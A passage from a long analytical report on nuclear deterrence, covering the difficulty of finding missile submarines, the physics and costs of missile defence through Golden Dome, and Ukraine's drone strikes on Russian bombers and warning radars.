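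Moscow knew about the danger well before it could remove it. In 1972 the CIA judged that the Soviet navy knew of American proposals to trail its missile submarines and expected to meet Western submarines on the routes to the open sea. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that official American statements since 1970 would have led a reasonable analyst to expect attacks on Soviet missile submarines.

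It is less clear when Soviet leaders learned how often the trailing succeeded. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s, and his spy ring operated until 1985. After the arrests, experts told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that the secrets included reports on how well American submarine-hunting tactics had worked. Those reports may have made quieter submarines more urgent, but the Soviet navy already had good reason to want them.

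The United States had reasons to keep its success secret, since the Soviet Union could respond more effectively if it knew which methods worked. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long found that states are more likely to reveal a secret military capability when they could duplicate it and doubt that the rival can counter it. By the time of Lehman's statement, Walker had also revealed much of what the Navy might have wanted to hide.

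### How long a search would take

A submarine that nobody has followed from port is much harder to find. Stefanick worked through an example with five Russian or Chinese missile submarines patrolling 3 million square kilometres. Each has its own zone of 600,000 square kilometres, and the Americans know where the zones are. Two American attack submarines search each zone at 10 kilometres an hour, detecting everything within 10 kilometres on either side. There are no false alarms, and nobody interferes with the search.

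Each pair covers 400 square kilometres an hour, so one sweep takes about 63 days. That would be enough to find a stationary submarine, but a moving one may move into an area the searchers have already covered. The chance of finding it within time *t* is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the time for one sweep. After three sweeps, or about six months, the chance of finding a given submarine is 95 per cent, but the chance of finding all five is only 77 per cent. After 60 days, the chance of finding all five is about 10 per cent.

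A search that slow is no use for a disarming first strike, although it might wear down a fleet during a long conventional war. The United States would also have to commit a fifth of its attack submarines to search one country's waters. It had 50 in 2022, compared with 96 in 1985, and would need many of them elsewhere in a war over Taiwan. Searching the American patrol areas in the Atlantic and Pacific would take about ten times as long because they are roughly ten times larger.

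An attack submarine searching a bastion also risks being detected. If the bastion's sensors are three times as likely to detect the submarine in any given hour as the submarine is to detect its target, there is a 75 per cent chance that the sensors detect it first. Russia has installed seabed sonar, and in 2017 China announced plans to spend about 2 billion yuan on an underwater surveillance network. Both countries also have large stocks of naval mines.

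An attacker could avoid having to search for missile submarines by waiting outside port and following each one as it left. The defender can counter this by routing its submarines over friendly sensors that would also detect anything behind them. American experts still disagree about how noisy China's submarines are, but a retired Navy intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that they were too quiet for the United States to be confident of finding them once a crisis had begun.

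### New ways of searching

Combining many sensors could reveal a submarine that no single sensor detects clearly. Each sensor can transmit only its own detections, which requires little data but loses faint signals. The sensors can instead send everything they record to a central computer, which can find fainter patterns, but this requires a much better communications network. Neural networks have improved the recognition of ships and submarines by sound, but in published tests they still do worse as the signal gets weaker relative to the noise. They also need training data, and a country can collect far more in its own waters than in an enemy's.

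Underwater drones could carry sensors closer to submarines. A Chinese study estimated that a large drone with an advanced power source could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, but only 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres an hour. No single drone could follow a nuclear-powered submarine for months, so drones would have to work in relays. Stefanick calculated that if drones could signal to each other over 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 of them. The submarine could probably hear the signals.

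At a million dollars each, those drones would cost $100 billion before repairs and replacements. The new American Columbia-class missile submarines cost a little more, at $128 billion according to *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?* (Cote, 2019). If AI-assisted research cut the price of each drone to $100,000, the total would fall to $10 billion. However, Stefanick expects that a drone quiet and durable enough for the job would cost nearly as much as an attack submarine.

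A submerged submarine leaves a wake that can reach the surface some distance behind it, where satellite radar can detect the disturbance. In Chinese simulations, the chances of detection fell dramatically when the submarine was slow or deep, or the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually both slow and deep. The United States and the Soviet Union studied the method from the 1970s, but there is no public evidence that it can reliably track submarines in the open ocean.

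A satellite could detect a submarine in the upper layers of the sea by shining a laser into the water and picking up the reflected light. Stefanick estimated that the laser would need to emit about 2,000 powerful pulses a second, and any other object of similar size could cause a false alarm. Clouds would often block the laser, since they cover between half and nearly four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

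Magnetic sensors detect the distortion a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, usually from about a kilometre away. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor must be eight times as sensitive to double its range. Some researchers claim that sensors using quantum effects could reach six kilometres, which would require about 216 times the sensitivity. Even with that range, they would be most useful for checking a place where another sensor had already detected something.

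### False alarms and decoys

Suppose a searcher divides 10 million square kilometres of ocean into a million patches, ten of which contain a submarine. The detector picks up a submarine 99 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of empty patches. One pass produces about 10 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1 per cent of alarms are submarines.

A second look at the same patches would leave about ten submarines and one false alarm if the submarines had not moved and the detector's errors were independent. But an underwater ridge that looks like a submarine on sonar will probably look like one every time, so the searcher may need a magnetic sensor to rule it out.

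The second look is much harder because the submarine moves. After an hour, a submarine travelling at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of 314 square kilometres. The searcher would have to check about 31 patches around each alarm, or 32,000 in total, which would produce about 32 new false alarms. A second look after three hours would produce nearly 290. Frequent looks therefore help, but they require many more satellites or drones. If the looks are too far apart, tracking software can join unrelated false alarms into what appears to be the path of a real submarine.

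A detection rate of 99 per cent is also very optimistic for a quiet submarine. With a rate of 50 per cent, a searcher who acted only after two alarms in a row would confirm just two or three of the ten submarines. Making the detector more sensitive would find more of them but also produce more false alarms.

Decoys can also defeat repeated looks, because looking again with the same kind of sensor will not separate convincing decoys from submarines. If the defender puts out ten such decoys for each submarine, two looks will leave about 98 decoys alongside the ten submarines. A simple decoy could play a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia has designed an underwater drone called Surrogat to imitate submarines, with an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres, but it is unclear whether it works reliably.

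### Whether the oceans will become transparent

Brixey-Williams (2020), in *Prospects for Game-Changers in Detection Technology*, pointed to the growing number of sensors, better signal processing and easier continuous observation as possible threats to submarines. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues published the same year, made a much stronger forecast that the oceans were, in most circumstances, at least likely to become transparent by the 2050s. It judged that better ways of avoiding detection would only reduce the probability of being detected from "very likely" to "likely".

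Stefanick instead expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. He argues that new sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than across a distant ocean, so they will help defenders find attack submarines sooner than they help attackers find missile submarines.

The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Stefanick's runs to 2045 and the Australian study covers a later period. Stefanick is more convincing about the next two decades, since he shows what each detection method would have to achieve and how a defender could disrupt it. His case is weaker for the 2050s, when sensors may exploit effects that nobody yet knows how to use. He also relies on public information, so he may underestimate secret methods, as many analysts did during the Cold War. The 2050s matter to governments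 buying submarines now, because the Columbia class should serve into the 2080s.

Recent programmes have not settled the dispute. In 2025 Chinese researchers reported testing a quantum magnetic sensor hung beneath an aerial drone. That September, China paraded large underwater drones in Beijing, and Australia agreed to spend A$1.7 billion on a fleet of its own, called Ghost Shark. In December Britain gave more details of Atlantic Bastion, a plan to combine drones, warships and aircraft to find Russian submarines in the North Atlantic. The Guardian has described many claims of progress in submarine detection, mostly from China, as speculative. No public test has shown any of these systems following a quiet missile submarine through a patrol.

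Stefanick expects that a rival would notice anyone building a surveillance network across an ocean and would have time to prepare jammers and decoys. Better software for existing microphones would be harder to notice, but it could work only where those microphones are already installed.

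## Missile defence from the ABM Treaty to Golden Dome

Missiles that survive an attack on their silos, trucks or submarines still have to reach their targets. The United States has spent more than 65 years and about $400 billion on ways to stop ballistic missiles in flight. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) concluded that no system so far had proved effective against realistic intercontinental missile threats. Russia and China still treat these defences as a danger to their deterrents. They have some reason to, because a defence that could not stop a full attack might stop the few missiles left after a first strike.

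### What a leaky defence can stop

Suppose a country has two layers of defence, each of which stops 80 per cent of the warheads that reach it, and the layers fail independently. One warhead in 25 then gets through both. If an enemy launched 300 warheads, 12 would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be about 5 in a million. If the country first destroyed 95 per cent of those warheads on the ground, its defences would face only 15. On average 0.6 would get through, and the chance of stopping them all would be 54 per cent.

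The defence therefore makes striking first more attractive. A country without it gains little by going first, because the rival's 15 surviving warheads would ruin it just as all 300 would. If the country has the defence, striking first could reduce its losses from a dozen cities to one or none. The rival also has more reason to fire early, because about 12 warheads arrive if it launches all 300 on warning, but probably one or none if it waits and loses most of them.

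A real defence can also run out of interceptors. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), the only system now protecting the continental United States from intercontinental missiles, has 44. Its crews would fire four or five at each target, so they could engage about ten. That could stop most of an attack by 15 warheads but would barely reduce an attack by 300.

By one estimate that the American Physical Society cites, Israeli and American systems intercepted 60 to 80 per cent of the medium-range missiles in an Iranian attack on Israeli air bases. Warheads from intercontinental missiles fly more than twice as fast, so that rate may be harder to achieve against them. If two layers of defence each stopped 80 per cent of warheads and failed independently, an average of 0.6 out of 15 would get through. But the layers may not fail independently, and a one-in-five chance that the same countermeasure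 defeats both would raise the average to about 3.5. Neither side could test this beforehand, and the rival's planners might assume that the defence works.

### Decoys and the cost-exchange ratio

An intercontinental missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. Its warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and spends less than a minute in the atmosphere before impact. GMD interceptors try to hit the warhead while it coasts. This may leave time for a second attempt, but it makes decoys easy to use, because in a vacuum a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can release many metal-coated balloons and hide the warhead inside one. It could also set off a nuclear explosion in space to blind the defender's radars. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometres across.

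GMD interceptors destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests after 1999. If each shot had an independent 55 per cent chance of hitting, at least one of four would hit 96 per cent of the time, but all four would fail if they were aimed at a decoy balloon. In tests that included decoys, the decoys were much brighter or much dimmer than the target, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use that difference. The Pentagon's testing office says GMD can stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, disputed the physicists' bleaker view when their first edition came out, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022).

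In missile defence, the cost-exchange ratio is the defender's cost of stopping one more warhead divided by the attacker's cost of adding it. Suppose the defender fires *k* interceptors, costing *c* each, at every object that might be a warhead. The attacker adds a missile costing *a* and *d* decoys costing *b* each. The ratio is

*kc*(1 + *d*) / (*a* + *db*).

A GMD interceptor costs about $70 million, and the American Physical Society puts the cost of an extra intercontinental missile at about $20 million. If the defender fires four interceptors at each incoming object and the attacker uses no decoys, the defender spends 14 times as much as the attacker. If each missile also carries ten convincing decoys, at an assumed $100,000 each, the ratio rises to about 150. The $20 million excludes the warhead and silo, but even if they tripled the missile's cost, the ratio with decoys would still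 be about 50. An attacker whose missiles have room for more warheads can add some without building more missiles.

A rich defender can sustain an unfavourable cost ratio for a while. With an economy 15 times the size of Russia's, the United States might manage a ratio of 14 but not 50. Against China, whose economy is much closer in size to America's, the limit would probably be lower. In this example, reliably telling warheads from decoys would save the defender far more than halving the price of its interceptors. Physicists and Pentagon advisers have for decades called for progress in telling them apart, and some people now expect AI to reverse the ratio in the defender's favour.

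### Why most orbiting interceptors are in the wrong place

The defender can avoid the decoys by hitting a missile before it releases them, while its engines are still burning. The exhaust also makes the missile easy to see at this stage. To get close enough to launch sites deep inside a large country, interceptors would have to be in orbit, only 300 to 500 kilometres up. A satellite at that height circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and cannot stay above one place.

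The physicists' panel considered interceptors that could reach a missile about 1,000 kilometres away. A circle of that radius covers less than 1 per cent of the area they would pass over, between 45° north and 45° south, so at any moment more than 99 per cent of them would be too far away to help. About 115 interceptors would be enough to have one within reach on average, but the panel estimated that always having one within reach would take 400.

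The figure of 400 is for a single Hwasong-15, a North Korean liquid-fuelled missile that burns for nearly five minutes. The newer Hwasong-18 uses solid fuel and burns for less than three. An interceptor used against it has little more than half as long to fly, so it covers only about a quarter of the area. The table gives the panel's estimates, with and without half a minute to decide whether to fire.

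| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed if they fire automatically | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These estimates leave Alaska and some northern cities undefended and assume that every interceptor works. Putting several interceptors on each satellite would not close the gaps in coverage. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *24 Space-Based Missile Defense Satellites Cannot Defend Against ICBMs* points out that if one interceptor is out of range, so are the other interceptors on the same satellite.

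The numbers grow so quickly because the attacker launches everything at once. Other interceptors move into range within about 200 seconds, so a constellation that can stop one missile can also stop several launched at longer intervals. A country that has just lost most of its missiles, and perhaps some of its communications, might not manage a simultaneous launch. Orbiting interceptors could therefore be much more effective against a damaged force than the table suggests. The American Physical Society notes that a constellation built to stop North Korean missiles would also threaten China's. It would not reach missiles from Russia's present launch sites if its orbits stayed below 45°, though the United States could later extend it.

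A rival might destroy some of the interceptor satellites to open a gap in the defence before launching its missiles. The interceptors could also attack other satellites, including those that warn of a missile launch, so both sides could enter a crisis fearing attacks on their satellites.

The panel estimated that 5,500 interceptors would cost between $100 billion and $180 billion to deploy. Matching each extra missile would cost the defender about 1,000 times what the attacker paid for it. These estimates use 2012 prices, and commercial rockets and satellites have become far cheaper since. But even if the system cost a tenth as much, the ratio would still be about 100 to 1.

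### From the ABM Treaty to the withdrawal of 2002

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up nationwide missile defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. A 1974 amendment reduced this to one site per country. Defences this small helped a country to retaliate by protecting its leaders or silos, but could not shield it from retaliation. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, while the United States closed its only site, in North Dakota, after a few months of operation. The treaty also banned testing or deploying interceptors in space.

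The treaty did not stop the growth of offensive forces, and each country eventually deployed more than 10,000 strategic warheads. The American Physical Society thinks fear of future defences was an important reason. A major weapon takes a decade or more to develop and has to remain useful for at least another decade, so planners had to guess what defences might exist 20 years later and tended to assume the worst.

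In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence of the whole country, and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) began research on lasers, particle beams and orbiting interceptors. Paul Nitze, by then a Reagan adviser, said in 1985 that such a defence should be cheaper to expand than the forces it had to stop (a cost-exchange ratio below one). SDI never produced a system that met this test.

The most practical design to come out of SDI was Brilliant Pebbles, a constellation of small interceptors. As FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) explains, each interceptor would have carried its own sensors, so it would not have needed separate satellites to detect missiles and guide it to them. The first Bush administration planned about 1,000, but the Clinton administration cancelled the programme.

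Soviet leaders first tried to stop SDI by negotiation. At Reykjavik in October 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States confined SDI research to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. The Soviet Union also had space weapons programmes, and in May 1987 it launched a mock-up of an orbiting laser station, which failed to reach orbit. But Soviet scientists, including the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, argued that decoys, faster-burning missiles and attacks on satellites would defeat SDI much more cheaply than copying it. Early in 1987 Gorbachev stopped making a treaty on medium-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI, and the two countries signed the treaty that December. It is therefore doubtful that the cost of a race to match SDI brought down the Soviet economy, although some of Reagan's admirers believe it did.

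The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because the second Bush administration wanted to defend against North Korea, Iran and Iraq. The administration rushed to install Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) interceptors by 2004, most of them before their design had passed an intercept test. Russia reacted mildly at first. President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. But Russia also abandoned START II, which had never come into force and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from its description of the attack that American defences should be able to stop.

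### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missile attacks by any country, including Russia and China. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the resulting Golden Dome programme, described a much narrower first aim. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage is to connect existing systems by 2028 to protect against a small attack by a country such as North Korea, or a surprise attack meant to kill American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add lasers and other technology that is not ready yet.

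Protecting leaders resembles the defence of a capital, which the ABM Treaty allowed, and would do little to weaken Russian or Chinese retaliation. But Russia and China also have to plan for the second stage, whose design the Pentagon has not published.

The programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said in November that the command system had passed several tests, but few details are public, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). AMAC, an advocacy group that supports the programme, reports in *Golden Dome Missile Shield Passes First Tests, Targets 2028 Launch* that work has started on a first site at Fort Story in Virginia.

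The orbiting interceptors are further off. Twelve companies are competing for $3.2 billion in prizes from the US Space Force, and by August 2026 they had passed ground tests of designs and components. Flight tests should begin in 2027. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* puts the first attempt to destroy a missile in flight in 2029 and the earliest purchases in 2030. SpaceX, one of the twelve, also has a $4.16 billion contract for tracking aircraft from space and a $2.29 billion contract for a data network. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports that a Senate committee objected to the lack of competition for both contracts.

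The Pentagon expects Golden Dome to cost $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion. The table also includes the American Physical Society's much narrower estimate.

| Estimate | Cost | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | $185 billion | About 10 years | Its own unpublished design |
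| CBO | $1.2 trillion | 20 years | A full system, including 7,800 orbiting interceptors |
| CBO, without orbiting interceptors | $448 billion | 20 years | The rest of the same system |
| American Physical Society | $100–180 billion | First deployment only | 5,500 orbiting interceptors and nothing else |

The CBO assumed that the orbiting interceptors would have to engage ten missiles at once, with two shots at each. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the CBO's reasoning at length. Each interceptor would cost $22 million, so the first 7,800 would cost about $172 billion, close to the physicists' figure. But the thin air at that height would drag each one down within about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000. Cheaper rockets would not lower the total much, because the CBO had already assumed a low launch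 price and launches made up less than 5 per cent of the total.

Guetlein says outside estimates misunderstand his design, but the Pentagon refused to brief the CBO on it. His $185 billion figure covers half as many years as the CBO's estimate and may leave out interceptors that the armed services buy from their own budgets. Defense One (2026) reports that he also said he will not put the orbiting interceptors into production if they are unaffordable. The $185 billion would therefore probably pay for a smaller system than the one Trump ordered. Even the system the CBO assessed could not stop a large Russian or Chinese attack.

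Guetlein acknowledged the cost-exchange problem in April, when he told senators that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper weapons could not work in the long run, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. Funding is a more immediate problem. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but the administration requested most of the next instalment through a separate budget bill that may never pass. In November the Senate's appropriators proposed $9.4 billion instead of the $17.1 billion requested through that bill, and called for an independent cost estimate.

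### Russia's new weapons

In March 2018 Putin presented several weapons that he said would defeat American missile defences. They included a large missile called Sarmat, which can carry many warheads and decoys, and a glider that manoeuvres in the atmosphere. Two others do not travel through space. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a nuclear warhead, and Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could fly around the defender's radars and approach from an unexpected direction. Russia said in October 2025 that it had tested both, and that Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours.

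Russia does not need Poseidon or Burevestnik to get past today's defences. Its existing missiles could overwhelm even the system the CBO imagined, and since the New START treaty expired in February 2026 no agreement has limited how many warheads they carry. The two weapons make more sense as insurance against a much better defence, or against a first strike that left Russia with few missiles. They may also be intended to impress the public and to give Russia something to bargain with.

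These weapons are slow, so they would be poor tools for a surprise attack on American forces. In Schelling's terms, they are less dangerous in a crisis than a fast, accurate missile in a vulnerable silo. Developing them carries other risks. American officials linked Burevestnik to a 2019 explosion at a Russian naval test site that killed at least five nuclear specialists.

### Why China is building more

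The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the most widely used independent estimates of nuclear arsenals. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, counted about 9,745 warheads in military stockpiles worldwide. China had 620 of them, up from about 600 a year earlier, according to Al Jazeera's *Nuclear risks rise as powers expand and modernise arsenals*. The Pentagon's estimates of China's arsenal rose from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024, and it expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China has also dug about 320 silos in three desert fields, which outside analysts noticed on satellite images in 2021.

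Missile defence clearly influenced some of China's weapons programmes. The Pentagon reported in 2019 that China justified its work on decoys, multiple warheads and gliders as necessary to defeat missile defences. In 2021 China reportedly tested a glider that went into orbit before descending. Such a weapon could approach the United States from the south, away from most US early-warning radars.

The timing fits less well. China kept a small arsenal for well over a decade after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, and it began work on the silo fields several years before Golden Dome. GMD had only 44 interceptors throughout the build-up. If four were needed for each warhead, about a dozen extra warheads would have used them all, and China added about 400.

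The other explanations fit different parts of the build-up. Fear of accurate American missiles would explain the silos, since an attacker aiming two warheads at each would need 640 warheads. It would also explain China's new ability to launch on warning. A possible war over Taiwan gives China a reason to want an arsenal large enough to discourage American nuclear threats. Chinese leaders may also think that a great power should have more weapons, or that the United States will treat China with more respect if it has a larger arsenal.

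It is hard to tell whether a nuclear build-up is a response to missile defence or to more accurate missiles, because a planner has to consider the two together. Suppose China wants ten warheads to reach their targets after an American first strike that destroys 95 per cent of its arsenal. If the United States has no missile defences, China needs 200 warheads. If American defences stop 80 per cent of the surviving warheads, it needs 1,000. It would also need 1,000 if there were no defences but the first strike destroyed 99 per cent of its arsenal.

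Missile defence therefore probably contributed to China's nuclear build-up, mainly by making accurate American missiles more threatening, but it can't by itself explain the build-up's size. Limiting American defences might slow the growth of China's arsenal without reversing it.

It is too early to tell from warhead counts whether China is responding to Golden Dome, because a decision to build more warheads would take years to show up in them. SIPRI's estimate of China's arsenal grew by only about 20 warheads in the programme's first year, compared with 100 the year before (Euromaidan Press, *SIPRI*, 2025).

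## Drone and cyber attacks on nuclear forces and their command networks

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but it has used drones to destroy Russian bombers designed to carry them and to damage a radar that warns Russia of nuclear attack. The drones cost far less than the satellites, sonar networks and interceptors in the earlier cases. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons. A cyberattack on the networks that carry nuclear orders could be more dangerous, but outsiders know much less about whether one would work.

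### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked four Russian air bases with 117 small drones, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* Ukraine's security service had spent about 18 months smuggling the drones into Russia and hiding them in cargo trucks, which it then sent near the bases. Two of the bases were more than 1,000 miles from Ukraine. A truck heading for a fifth base, Ukrainka, near the Chinese border, caught fire on the way.

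Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* reports that operators launched the drones remotely through Russia's mobile phone network. Accounts differ on how much the drones did by themselves after launch. CSIS describes software that recognised Russian aircraft and attacked them independently, while Meduza's *Untangling Operation ‘Spiderweb’* (2025) reports that human operators chose the targets.

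Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, and President Zelensky said half of them were beyond repair. American officials estimated that Ukraine had hit up to 20 and destroyed around ten, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, used satellite images and official statements to reach a likely total of seven Tu-95MS bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a transport aircraft.

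The percentages vary even more, because analysts compare the losses with different fleets. Eleven bombers are about 9 per cent of the 126 that CSIS estimates Russia had. The Insider's *Caught in the “Spiderweb”* (2025) puts the loss at about 20 per cent of the Tu-95MS and Tu-22M3 bombers that were fit for combat.

The attack did little to weaken Russia's ability to retaliate against the United States. By CSIS's figures, bombers carry 586 of Russia's 2,832 strategic warheads, so even losing every bomber would leave more than 2,200 warheads on missiles. Replacing the lost bombers will be slow, however, because Russia no longer makes either type and produces about one strategic bomber a year.

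### Why the bombers were exposed

The bombers were parked in the open, protected by little more than car tyres laid across them. Wohlstetter had warned about parked bombers in the 1950s, and Ukrainian drones had damaged at least two at Engels, a base in southern Russia, in 2022. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, writes that Russian officials began discussing shelters in 2022 but had built none by June 2025. Planners assumed that nobody would risk a nuclear response by attacking the bombers, and commanders worried that hangars would slow take-off and tie the aircraft to a few airfields. A few days before the attack, the defence minister saw a model of a half-open fabric hangar, which would not have stopped a drone.

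Some people blamed New START, the US-Russian arms treaty, for keeping the bombers in view of satellites. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Meduza that the treaty allowed hangars.

The 117 drones cost less than $1,000 each, or less than $117,000 in total, excluding the trucks and 18 months of secret work. Shooting them down could have cost much more. The US Army pays $130,000 for one Coyote anti-drone interceptor, so firing one at each drone would cost about $15 million. Solid shelters would last through many attacks and would work even if nobody saw the drones in time. Russia therefore had a fairly simple countermeasure and three years' notice, but its armed forces did not adopt it.

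After the attack, Russia moved many of its bombers to the Far East. A Tu-95MS based at Ukrainka now spends about 23 hours in the air on a mission against Ukraine, compared with four or five before. The Insider reports that the plane's engines are limited to 200 flying hours a year, which eight or nine such missions would use up. Even so, Russia has flown more missions than before.

The move also concentrated the fleet. Antena 3's *De ceva vreme, Ucraina distruge „discret” flota de bombardiere strategice ale Rusiei* (2026) reproduces an open-source analyst's satellite images from 11 September 2026, which showed 50 heavy bombers at Ukrainka. Centrum.cz's *Putinovy bombardéry mizí rychleji, než ukazovaly západní odhady* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence put the whole heavy fleet at 62 in August. If both figures are right, about four-fifths of Russia's heavy bombers were at one airfield.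 They are much further from Ukraine there, but they would be an even better target for another attack launched from a truck nearby. They also still stop at bases further west to refuel and load missiles, and Ukraine wrecked at least two more Tu-95s at Engels in July and August 2026.

### What Russian doctrine allowed

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists conditions in which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One is an attack on important state or military facilities whose loss "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". The document also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state takes part in it or supports it. The 2020 version allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack only if the attack threatened "the very existence of the state". The 2024 version lowers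 that threshold to a "critical threat" to sovereignty and territorial integrity, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*.

CSIS thinks Spider's Web, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers, met the condition in Russia's nuclear doctrine about disrupting its nuclear forces. Podvig disagrees because Russia would retaliate mainly with missiles, while bombers would play "at best a supporting role". His reading fits the doctrine's wording better, since Russia could still have retaliated with more than 2,000 warheads. The doctrine also permits nuclear use without requiring it, and leaves the decision to the president. Starchak adds that Russia had made the bombers ordinary military targets by using them for conventional attacks in Syria and Ukraine.

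President Putin told President Trump that Russia would have to respond. Putin's spokesman said only that Russia would do so "as and when our military deems it appropriate", according to The Moscow Times (2025). Russia went from launching about 90 drones and missiles a day at Ukraine in January to 140 a day in August. But it had launched a record 472 drones the night before Spider's Web, so it might have increased its attacks anyway.

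In January 2026 Russia fired an Oreshnik, a missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at western Ukraine. WTOP News' *Ukrainian drone attack in Russia kills 1 following Moscow’s intense bombardment* (2026) describes the launch as a warning to Kyiv and NATO. The launch came after progress in talks on how Ukraine's allies would defend the country after a peace deal, and the report does not connect it with the bombers.

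### The strikes on warning radars

Ukraine had already attacked a more sensitive part of Russia's nuclear system. On 22 May 2024 its drones damaged at least one of two early-warning radars at Armavir, near the Black Sea. Days later another drone flew more than 1,800 kilometres to a radar at Orsk, near Kazakhstan, according to a Ukrainian source in The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning System in Orenburg* (2024). Satellite images showed signs of fire at the site but no damage to the radar.

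A Ukrainian intelligence source said both radars monitored Ukrainian forces. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, thought this was partly true of Armavir, which could probably detect some of the American-supplied ballistic missiles that Ukraine fired towards Crimea. Orsk was too far away to help Russia in the war. American officials complained to Ukraine, fearing that Russia would see the strikes as an attempt to weaken its nuclear deterrent. Liang (2024), in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, reports that a Russian deputy foreign minister threatened an "asymmetrical response" and accused the United States of irresponsibly failing to stop the strikes.

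Russia has other warning sensors, so Acton doubted that the damage mattered much by itself. He worried more that Russian leaders might expect Ukraine to hit more radars, perhaps on American instructions, and fear that the United States was preparing to strike first. They would then be more likely to mistake a false alarm for an attack. Acton thought Russia was unlikely to use nuclear weapons but might raise the alert level of its forces to frighten Ukraine into stopping.

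### What Russia's restraint can tell other states

Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council sees Spider's Web as evidence that analysts exaggerate the risk of nuclear escalation from conventional attacks on nuclear forces, except when those attacks threaten a large part of an arsenal. The episode counts against the idea that any conventional attack on nuclear forces will automatically start a nuclear war. It also shows the limits of nuclear threats, since Ukraine attacked the bombers despite Russia's published warnings.

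The absence of nuclear escalation after an attack is only weak evidence that the risk is small. If each of ten similar attacks had carried a 5 per cent chance of nuclear escalation, there would still have been about a 60 per cent chance that none of them escalated. Few governments would knowingly accept the remaining 40 per cent chance of nuclear war.

The attacker's identity probably also mattered. Ukraine could not follow its drones with a nuclear strike, so Russia had time to assess its losses. If the United States had destroyed the same bombers, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether missiles would follow. CSIS finds that Russia has generally reacted more sharply when it believed Western countries had helped with an attack. In November 2024, for example, it fired its first Oreshnik missile at Ukraine after Ukraine used Western missiles against Russian territory.

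Other governments may still conclude that such attacks are safe. Massa suggests that drones and other advanced conventional weapons could help the United States threaten China's growing nuclear arsenal. Trinkunas and Lin see a danger in this reasoning, because an attacker may expect its victim to hesitate before answering a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, even after losing many of its own. Drones are unlikely to break open a silo, but Starchak points out that similar operations could target submarines in port and missile systems at known locations, which are much more important to Russia's deterrent than bombers.

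### Entanglement

James Acton calls conventional and nuclear forces "entangled" when they share bases, sensors or communications, or are otherwise hard to attack separately. The Armavir radar was entangled because it was used to detect both an American nuclear attack and conventional missiles near Crimea.

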